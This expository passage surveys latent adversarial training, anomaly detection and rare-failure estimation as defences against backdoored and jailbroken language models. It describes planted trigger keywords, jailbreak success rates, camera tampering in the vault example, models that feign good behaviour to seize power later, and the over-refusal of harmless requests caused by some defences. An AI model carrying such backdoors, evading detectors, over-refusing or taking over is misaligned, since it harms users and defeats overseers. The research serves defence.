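Latent adversarial training (LAT), as researchers now use it, keeps the limit on size and usually drops Jermyn's limit on how many activations may change. It works as follows:

1. Choose a layer. Call the part of the network up to that layer f, and the rest g.
2. Run a training input x through f to get its activations, f(x).
3. Let the adversary search for a perturbation δ, a list of numbers to add to those activations, that makes the loss as large as possible. It follows the gradient for several steps, and shrinks δ whenever it exceeds a fixed length ε.
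4. Hold δ fixed and adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss.
5. Repeat with other inputs.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the goal as:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L( g( f(xᵢ) + δᵢ ), yᵢ ) ]

Here θ stands for all the network's weights, xᵢ is the i-th training input, and yᵢ is the output it should produce. The loss L increases as the actual output gets further from yᵢ. ‖δᵢ‖ is the length of the perturbation. The adversary can reach any point within distance ε of f(xᵢ), a region called a ball of radius ε.

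Suppose a toy model has one activation, h, which is 0 on every ordinary input and 1 on a secret trigger. The model outputs an amount of harm, max(0, wh − 1), and the weight w starts at 4, so the output is 0 on ordinary inputs and 3 on the trigger. The correct output is always 0, and the loss is the square of the output. Ordinary training never includes the trigger, so the loss is 0 and w stays at 4.

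Now let an adversary change h by up to ε = 0.5. Its best choice is δ = 0.5, which produces an output of 4 × 0.5 − 1 = 1 and a loss of 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1, so a learning rate of 1 lowers w from 4 to 3. Further steps continue the trend:

| Weight w | Worst output the adversary can cause | Output on the real trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (start) | 1 | 3 |
| 3 (after one step) | 0.5 | 2 |
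| 2.5 (after two steps) | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 2 (limit) | 0 | 1 |

The method is attractive because training makes the trigger less harmful without anyone knowing what the trigger is. But training stops once the adversary can no longer cause harm, and the real trigger still produces an output of 1.

### Perturbations without a target

Casper and colleagues perturbed activations during training to guard against unforeseen failures on real inputs, not against attackers who can edit activations. They planted eight backdoors in each model, trained it further on data without the triggers, and tested it on real inputs.

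The experiments compared latent adversarial training (LAT) with random perturbations of the same size and with ordinary adversarial training. For text, the ordinary method perturbed the embeddings, the numbers that represent each word as it enters the network. Because improving robustness often reduces accuracy, the experiments tested each method at several strengths and measured the area under the curve of its best trade-offs between robustness and accuracy.

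On photographs, LAT improved this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training, both for new kinds of attack and for backdoors triggered by a small image patch. For backdoors triggered by natural features of a photograph, the advantage was only 1.5%. On Redwood's injury data, LAT did about 1% better both on the contractors' attacks and on backdoors.

The researchers also planted the same backdoors in Llama 2, a text generator, before training it on each of two datasets. LAT removed the backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training with one dataset and worse with the other. Under some settings, LAT, ordinary adversarial training and random perturbations all made a backdoor more entrenched. LAT was also harder to set up than ordinary adversarial training, because results depended heavily on the choice of layer and the researchers had no principled way to choose ε. The study's strong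 result is therefore for image classification, and its evidence for language models is weak.

### Perturbations that aim for a known failure

Sheshadri and colleagues obtained larger effects with language models by having the adversary push the model towards a particular kind of bad output, such as compliance with a harmful request, instead of just increasing the loss on the good output. If ỹ is the bad output, the adversary chooses δ to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ). The researchers usually perturbed four evenly spaced layers, with a separate limit on the size of the perturbation at each. Targeting a failure requires examples of it, so the method no longer covers failures that nobody has imagined.

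They tested it on five language models in which other researchers had planted backdoors. A keyword made each model give harmful answers. Sheshadri and colleagues assumed that developers knew roughly what the harmful answers looked like but not the keyword. They first tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and then added LAT. A reward model scored how safe the answers were, with higher scores for safer answers. The table gives results for four of the models:

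| Model | Keyword present, before training | Keyword present, after DPO | Keyword present, after DPO with LAT | No keyword, after DPO with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| B | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| C | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| D | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

DPO alone left most of the backdoors largely intact and strengthened the one in the fifth model. Adding LAT made answers much safer in every case. The last two columns show that the keyword still lowered the scores, especially for model C, although Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the problem Hubinger and colleagues had found. An odd keyword might slightly lower the score of a harmless answer, but the backdoor may also have partly survived. The adversary was also set up to look for a known kind of bad behaviour, an advantage developers would lack with an unknown backdoor.

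The researchers also trained Llama 3 8B to refuse harmful requests and tested it with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. They measured general ability with MMLU, a large multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

| | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success of six kinds of harmful request | 19.6% | 6.0% | 1.8% |
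| Success of the attack that worked best on the original | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Latent adversarial training (LAT) cut successful attacks by more than two thirds compared with refusal training alone, and lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 percentage points. It perturbed the embeddings as well as deeper layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of perturbing the deeper layers. People searching by hand could still find prompts that got past the model. When the adversary was untargeted rather than targeted, LAT worked about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

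LAT also needs little compute. On Llama 2, the researchers compared it with R2D2, a defence that searches for attacks in real text during training. LAT did at least as well on all but one measure, using fewer than 1/700 as many passes through the network. An adversary can adjust activations smoothly by following a gradient, but to find an attack in text it has to try word substitutions one at a time.

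The third application was unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge. Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, correctly answered 62.5% of a set of questions about potentially dangerous biology. An existing unlearning method lowered this to 37.4%, and adding LAT lowered it to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then trained the models up to 20 times on the same two examples of the forgotten material. Accuracy rose to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it.

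Sheshadri and colleagues hoped that LAT would remove the parts of a network responsible for unwanted behaviour, and they say their results support but do not confirm that it does. The relearning test suggests that the removal was incomplete, since two examples could hardly teach a model that much biology from nothing. LAT did make the knowledge somewhat harder to recover.

LAT reduced general ability by varying amounts. In nine of ten comparisons on the backdoored models, adding LAT to DPO lowered the MMLU score by about one point or less, and in the tenth by 2.3 points. When the researchers made Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter books, its MMLU score fell from 46.7% to 45.6% without LAT and to 43.9% with it.

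### A baseline for newer defences

By 2025 other groups had developed variants of the method. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, describe one that skips the adversary's search and instead removes a single direction associated with refusing from the activations. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) presents a more efficient version that avoids updating all of a model's parameters.

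In 2026 researchers have mostly used targeted LAT as a baseline for new methods. Chen and colleagues argue that its adversary is too narrow, because each search produces one perturbation aimed at one fixed kind of harmful answer. Their adversary searches for 64 directions at once that change a later layer strongly and in different ways, without specifying any harmful answer. The table gives their harmful compliance scores, from 0 to 100, averaged over seven kinds of attack.

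| Model | Harmful compliance: original → targeted LAT → new method | Ability tests: original → targeted LAT → new method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 → 10.2 → 4.1 | 79.4% → 75.1% → 76.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.7 → 6.6 → 4.2 | 63.9% → 61.9% → 63.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.8 → 12.7 → 5.3 | 58.1% → 56.8% → 57.3% |

Targeted LAT hardly helped against attacks that disguise a request as computer code. On Llama-3-8B, for example, it lowered the score from 22.3 to 19.2, while the new method lowered it to 8.3.

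Chen and colleagues also report that targeted LAT made Llama-3-8B refuse 38.4% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, up from 10.0%. This figure may be unreliable, because each of the four older defences in the paper multiplies the original refusal rate by almost exactly the same factor on all three models. For targeted LAT the factor is 3.86, and separate measurements are unlikely to agree so closely.

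*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) compares LAT with a defence that adjusts a model's activations while it is in use. LAT made three of the four models safer than this defence could. On the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, both methods were about equally safe, but LAT left the model less useful. LAT also trained on about twice as much data, and developers cannot adjust its balance between safety and usefulness after training.

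Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, question the choice of training inputs. They point out that adversarially trained models may refuse an elaborate attack but still comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense. Such prompts are ordinary language missing from the training data, and because the adversary searches near each training example, it may never get close to them. Hu and colleagues therefore generate a wide variety of natural prompts and perturb those, and they report much greater robustness than earlier methods.

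Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, train a model without perturbing its activations. They train it to have the same activations just before it answers a harmful request as it has just before it answers a disguised version of that request. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning against each of five undefended models broke nearly all of them almost every time. Against the defended versions, its success rate fell to near zero on three. All the activations used in this training come from real prompts, but the training covers only disguises that somebody has already produced.

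### Why passing the test certifies nothing

A perturbation doesn't correspond to any known input, so the adversary's success or failure doesn't provide either of the probabilities in Hubinger's penalty. Christiano's two conditions are that good models can pass and that the adversary can easily catch bad ones. Whether LAT meets them depends on the radius ε, and nobody knows what ε should be.

If ε is too small, the adversary can miss the trigger. In the toy model, an adversary with ε = 0.2 can't cause harm even at the start, because 4 × 0.2 − 1 is negative. The model passes at once and keeps its full response to the trigger. Developers would need a radius of at least 1 to include the trigger's state, but they can't measure that distance without knowing the trigger.

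A commenter on Jermyn's post described how this could happen with RSA-2048. A single activation might stay near zero until the factors appear in the model's input, and then become very large. A Surgeon limited to small changes couldn't produce that jump directly. It would have to make small changes to many earlier activations that together caused it, which might be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter suggested limiting the total change instead, so that the Surgeon could make one large change or many small ones, though someone would still have to choose the limit.

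A larger radius includes states that no input can cause. If h can never exceed 1 in the toy model, an adversary with ε = 1.5 makes the model train against impossible values. This does no harm in a model with one weight, but in a real network it could use up capacity or make the model refuse harmless requests. With no limit on the radius, even a good model would fail. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) argues that someone who controls a language model's embeddings directly could in principle make it produce any sentence. Ordinary users don't have that control, because they can only choose words from a fixed vocabulary.

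*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a related result about steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations at every word. Finitely many prompts fit within a limited length, so they produce only finitely many activation states in a continuous space. Under the theorem's assumptions, a steered state almost surely matches none of them. A vector chosen to match a real prompt at one position almost surely fails to match that prompt at the next.

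The theorem concerns exact matches, and a state very close to a reachable one would presumably lead to much the same behaviour. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered states come to reachable ones, though in tests on three small models the steered states were far from the activations that any word produced. LAT's perturbations differ from steering vectors in that the adversary can choose a different change for each word. Like steering, though, LAT doesn't check that a prompt could have the same effect. The adversary adds whatever raises the loss. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that real inputs cannot produce every state, but they see the adversary's extra freedom as an advantage because it might expose failures that a search through inputs would miss.

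Robustness to prompts and robustness to changed activations can be very different. Mishra and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B before and after LAT:

| | Simple text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| After LAT | 0% | 91.0% |

LAT stopped the text attack completely, which is the kind of protection its developers wanted. Steering still worked nearly every time, so LAT had not made the model safe under every change to its activations. This does not show that some prompt would work equally well.

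The search may also miss the worst point in the ball, because the adversary follows a gradient for only a limited number of steps. Hu and colleagues set the radius to infinity and limited only the number of steps, to have fewer settings to tune. The strength of their test therefore depends on how long the adversary searches, and there is no boundary within which developers could say the model is safe.

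To turn a pass into a worst-case guarantee, developers would have to show that every input the model could receive produces activations inside one of the tested balls, and that no point in those balls leads to unacceptable behaviour. None of these experiments attempts to show either. A secret trigger makes the first especially hard to show, because it is meant to put the model in a state that training never reached.

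## Explaining models to catch anomalies and rare failures

Latent adversarial training can make a model safer without anyone learning why the model behaves as it does, which is partly why passing the test guarantees so little. After its 2021 report, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) looked for an explanation of a network's good behaviour that a computer could use, even if people couldn't understand it. The computer would use the explanation to detect when the usual reason for that behaviour no longer applied, or to estimate how often the network would fail on inputs nobody had tried.

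### An estimate that new arguments can change

Proving that a large network never misbehaves is probably out of reach, so ARC settled for heuristic explanations, which are weaker than proofs. A heuristic explanation derives an estimate of a network's behaviour from its structure. Further arguments can change that estimate, whereas they can't overturn a correct proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) bases such estimates on treating two quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason not to.

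For example, how many pairs of primes below 1,000 differ by two, as 11 and 13 do? There are 168 primes below 1,000, so 16.8% of the numbers in this range are prime. If n and n + 2 were unrelated, there would be about 1,000 × 0.168² ≈ 28 pairs. But they are related, and each argument about how changes the estimate:

| Argument added | Estimated pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 28 |
| If n is odd, n + 2 is odd too | 56 |
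| Both avoid multiples of 3 in 1/3 of cases, not (2/3)² = 4/9 | 42 |
| Both avoid multiples of 5 in 3/5 of cases, not (4/5)² = 16/25 | 39 |
| The same correction for every larger prime | 37 |

The true number is 35, so the estimate ends up close, even though none of these steps proves anything and the first correction overshoots. Someone who mentioned only the argument about odd numbers could have left the estimate far too high. Christiano, Neyman and Xu therefore ask for a general procedure that accepts sensible arguments of this kind but not spurious ones, which they leave as an open problem. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it predicts that the next argument will raise its estimate, the estimate should already be higher.

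The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now usually calls these mechanistic estimates, to contrast them with sampling. One ARC researcher illustrates the difference with the numbers up to 2³⁰, scoring each +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 100 of them and 60 score +1. Sampling puts the average score at (60 − 40)/100 = 0.2. A mechanistic estimate might start from the presumption that both scores are equally common and that different numbers are unrelated. Under ARC's rule against assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, the estimate then changes only for the 100 numbers checked, giving an average of 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002.

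### Behaving well for the usual reason

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies this idea to the diamond in the vault. Suppose three cameras all show the diamond in thousands of training cases without tampering. If the predictor computed each picture separately, their agreement would be a remarkable coincidence. The pictures agree because they all depend on one internal calculation, which a person would describe as the diamond being there. If a thief covers each lens with a photograph of the diamond, the cameras still agree, but mechanistic anomaly detection would flag the case because that calculation no longer explains their agreement.

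This would avoid the problem of the human simulator, since nobody trains a reporter to answer questions in human terms. Unlike most deception probes, it also needs no examples of the bad behaviour. Filan (2023), interviewing ARC's Mark Xu, introduced it as a way to detect bad behaviour without knowing exactly what it looks like. But developers still need training cases they know are free of tampering, and an alarm shows only that something is different.

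David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that anyone can define "the usual reason" well enough. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, he imagines a robber who tries to steal the diamond with a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in training, and an AI that defeats them with its own swarm. The diamond is safe, but for a new reason, so the detector would probably raise a false alarm. His former colleagues accept this for outlandish cases, but Matolcsi suspects that a new type of drill would also trigger a false alarm. A looser definition could miss real attacks, because a model that behaves well in training to gain power later is acting for the same reason when it seizes that power.

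ARC's proposed remedy relies on half-finished tampering making the cameras disagree. If someone deletes half the actions in an honest plan to protect the diamond, the cameras may show an empty vault, but they will all show the same thing. If the plan was to tamper with the cameras, one may now show a diamond and another an empty vault. Developers could use the predictor to test many partial plans and look for such disagreement. This fails when a robber is also tampering with the cameras, because half of an honest defence protects only half of them, so the cameras can disagree even though the plan was honest. Matolcsi reports that ARC had no solution for that case.

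### Tests of anomaly detectors

Experimenters had no heuristic explanations of large networks, so they looked for simpler signs of an anomaly. Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research built four text datasets for *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), one of them a version of the vault. Each example comes with several measurements of whether something good happened. Some examples are trusted and contain no tampering. When all the measurements in an untrusted example are positive, either the good outcome happened or something interfered with the measurements, and the detector has to distinguish the two cases.

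Several methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets, but none matched a detector that had the right labels. The model in these tests only predicts measurements and has no incentive of its own to tamper with them. Roger and colleagues recommended that later work train an AI to act, then measure more directly whether it had succeeded.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports tests of anomaly detectors on models like those of Mallen and colleagues, which answer correctly for Alice and make systematic errors for Bob. The researchers fitted detectors to a model's internal features in one setting, then used them to flag any examples from a second setting that looked substantially different. They tried many features and scoring rules. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The researchers think such detectors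 may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses would need better detectors and evaluation methods.

These results show that the obvious substitute for explaining a model's behaviour, measuring how unusual its activations are, is unreliable even on models whose errors follow a simple rule. They don't refute ARC's proposal, because the detectors contain no explanation of the model's behaviour.

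### Failures too rare to sample

ARC's other use for explanations is low-probability estimation. Suppose a model fails on one input in 100,000, and developers can test it on only 10,000. They have less than a one in ten chance of seeing a failure. With a second model that fails on one input in a trillion, they would almost certainly see none, so a test with no failures hardly distinguishes the two. Over a billion uses, though, the first model would fail about 10,000 times and the second probably never.

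In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often a random input would make a particular unlikely word a small language model's top choice for the next word. To check the estimates, they found the true rates by running the models on billions of inputs. They gave each method only enough compute to run a model on about 65,000 inputs.

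Two of the methods use importance sampling, which tests inputs that are more likely to cause the rare output and then corrects the estimate for that choice. Suppose the output appears only when an input contains two particular words, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the true rate is 1 in 100 million. If the tester raises the probability of each word to 1 in 10, both appear in 1% of the inputs. These inputs are now a million times more common than they should be, so the tester counts each one as a millionth of a case. The estimate is then 0.01 × 0.000001, which equals the true rate.

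The other two methods run ordinary inputs through the model and extrapolate from the activations. One fits a bell curve to the gap between the rare word's score and the top score. The other splits the final activations into two parts and assumes they are independent, so it can pair the first part from one input with the second part from any input. A thousand inputs then give a million combinations.

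These are the average errors on two of the models over eight kinds of input, where lower is better:

| Method | One model | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| The same guess for every word | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Bell curve | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Two independent parts | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Importance sampling, changing each position separately | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Importance sampling, by a random walk through inputs | 3.3 | 3.2 |

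Importance sampling did best on average, although splitting the activations beat the random walk on several kinds of input. This is awkward for ARC because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the failure, and relaxed adversarial training is meant for cases where nobody can find them. The activation methods don't need such inputs, and Hilton says in the talk *Low probability estimation* that they still beat ordinary sampling.

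*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no trigger and estimates a rate of zero. Extrapolating from activations tends to overestimate the rate, because seemingly unrelated parts can depend on each other. The paper's alternative breaks a rare event into steps. If 1% of inputs reach a certain score, 1% of those reach a higher one, and 1% of those produce the output, the overall rate is one in a million, but each step is common enough to observe.

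### An estimate to train against

Low-probability estimation could provide the chance of misbehaviour used in Hubinger's penalty, without anyone having to produce an input that makes the model misbehave. The adversary would propose a distribution of inputs, an estimator would calculate how often the model fails on them, and developers would train the model to lower that estimate.

Matolcsi thinks simpler versions of this could be useful, but he lists several obstacles in *Low Probability Estimation*. It is hard to describe a distribution in which every input looks realistic, and to guess without an example that a model will misbehave on it. Training against the estimate could also teach the model to exploit the estimator's errors.

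A trigger such as the factors of RSA-2048 is harder still. An adversary who doesn't know the factors can only propose something like random numbers of the right length, and the chance of drawing a factor is less than one in 10³⁰⁰. Even a perfect estimate of the probability of failure would be that small, too small to affect training. Matolcsi says ARC accepts that it will need a more sophisticated version for this case and knows of no proposed solution.

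### When a backdoor is detectable

Christiano, Hilton and two co-authors proved when detection is possible in a simpler setting, where chance picks the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) describes a game:

1. An attacker starts with an ordinary function and learns which randomly drawn input will be the trigger.
2. The attacker changes the function's answer on the trigger, while leaving its answers almost everywhere else the same.
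3. A defender receives the changed function and one input, and has to say whether the input is the trigger or just another random draw.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, defending a function against backdoors is exactly as hard as learning that kind of function from examples. The defender can label random inputs with the suspicious function, fit new functions to small batches of them, and take a vote among the new functions' outputs on the input in question. The backdoor affects so few inputs that the labels are almost certainly correct. If the vote disagrees with the suspicious function, the input is probably the trigger.

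When computing power is limited, defence can be easier than learning. A decision tree, for instance, reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. To change the answer for one random input without disturbing many others, the attacker usually has to add a long series of questions. The defender can flag any input that takes unusually many questions.

But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for every function that a circuit of reasonable size can compute. An attacker can scramble such a function so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its answers. This rules out an efficient method that inspects any finished network and always recognises the trigger, though it doesn't show that ordinary training produces scrambled networks. ARC therefore hopes to watch a network throughout training and record each piece of structure as it forms,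 before anything could hide it.

### What ARC can explain so far

ARC's recent work tries to beat sampling. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that some mechanistic method, given suitable advice about a network's structure, estimates the network's behaviour at least as accurately as random sampling with the same compute. This gives a large ambition a measurable test, and the results so far are for very simple networks:

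| Network | State of the estimate in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Wide networks with random weights | Proved to need less computation than sampling |
| Trained, 10 parameters | Nearly exact |
| Trained, 32 parameters | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| Trained, 432 parameters | Less efficient than sampling |

The proof is in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (an MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network of successive layers). The method starts with the known distribution of inputs and uses a bell curve plus corrections to calculate how each layer changes it, without ever running the network. For a network with n neurons in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of about ε, while this method takes time proportional to n/ε².

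In tests with 256 neurons per layer, the new method sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations as sampling. It did even better on rare events. With the compute for 10,000 samples, sampling gives little information about events much rarer than one in 10,000, but the new method's estimates were sometimes within 30% of the true probability for events as rare as one in a million. But it often took longer to run than sampling because nobody had optimised it for the hardware.

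A random network hasn't learned any behavior that could be hidden. Training makes particular deviations from the bell curve important, but the method leaves them out. ARC suspects that "advice" updated at every step of training could identify these deviations, but hasn't worked out how. It has also launched a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes to improve the estimates for random networks.

The trained networks come from the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny models for simple tasks. The one with ten parameters picks the smaller of two numbers. By checking how its weights divide up the possible inputs, ARC's researchers calculated that it is wrong about once in 13,000 cases. Measuring that rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of samples. The network with 432 parameters finds the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time.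 The researchers found that several of its 16 neurons keep track of the largest number seen so far, or the largest with one number left out. Most of the others are too densely connected to explain this way. ARC says that matching sampling would be a major breakthrough even for a network this small.

Anomaly detection has become an optional part of ARC's plan. The ARC researcher who gave the prime-factor example writes that nobody has turned anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC tries to explain why networks perform well at all.

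### Doubts about large models

Paul Christiano, who returned to run ARC in 2026, describes its two bets in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. Mathematicians similarly believe that a surprising pattern has a reason, which Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle. The second, riskier bet is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, and Christiano gives this less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI at about 10%, and says it "can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks". If the approach fails, he thinks there is a good chance ARC will know within a year.

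Matolcsi is more pessimistic. He asks for the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words, writes at least a hundred words ending in a threat to kill the user. A story could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that he can't see how anyone would add up their probabilities. If the model can also search the internet, the answer depends on what it finds there. Facts outside the model also matter if it misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If each property appears in two of every 10,000 prompts and the three are independent, the probability of all three is (2/10,000)³, or about one in 100 billion. But unkind prompts may well tend to be untrue too, and an analysis of the model's weights need not include that fact about people.

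ARC proposes to measure the world by sampling and to analyse only the model mechanistically, because training may have shaped the model to fool people, while nothing has shaped the world's data that way. This division seems reasonable, but ARC has spent little time working it out and has tested its methods mainly on input distributions it chose itself.

Even a successful estimator would need a definition of failure. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that whether an action serves someone's intent depends on that person and the circumstances, so analyzing the model's computation can't establish it. Christiano would use the estimator to calculate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. He expects this probability to rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, unless it does so in a way that the investigation would miss. He suggests investigating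 at a more revealing time, such as after shutting down every AI, but concedes that this is far from foolproof.
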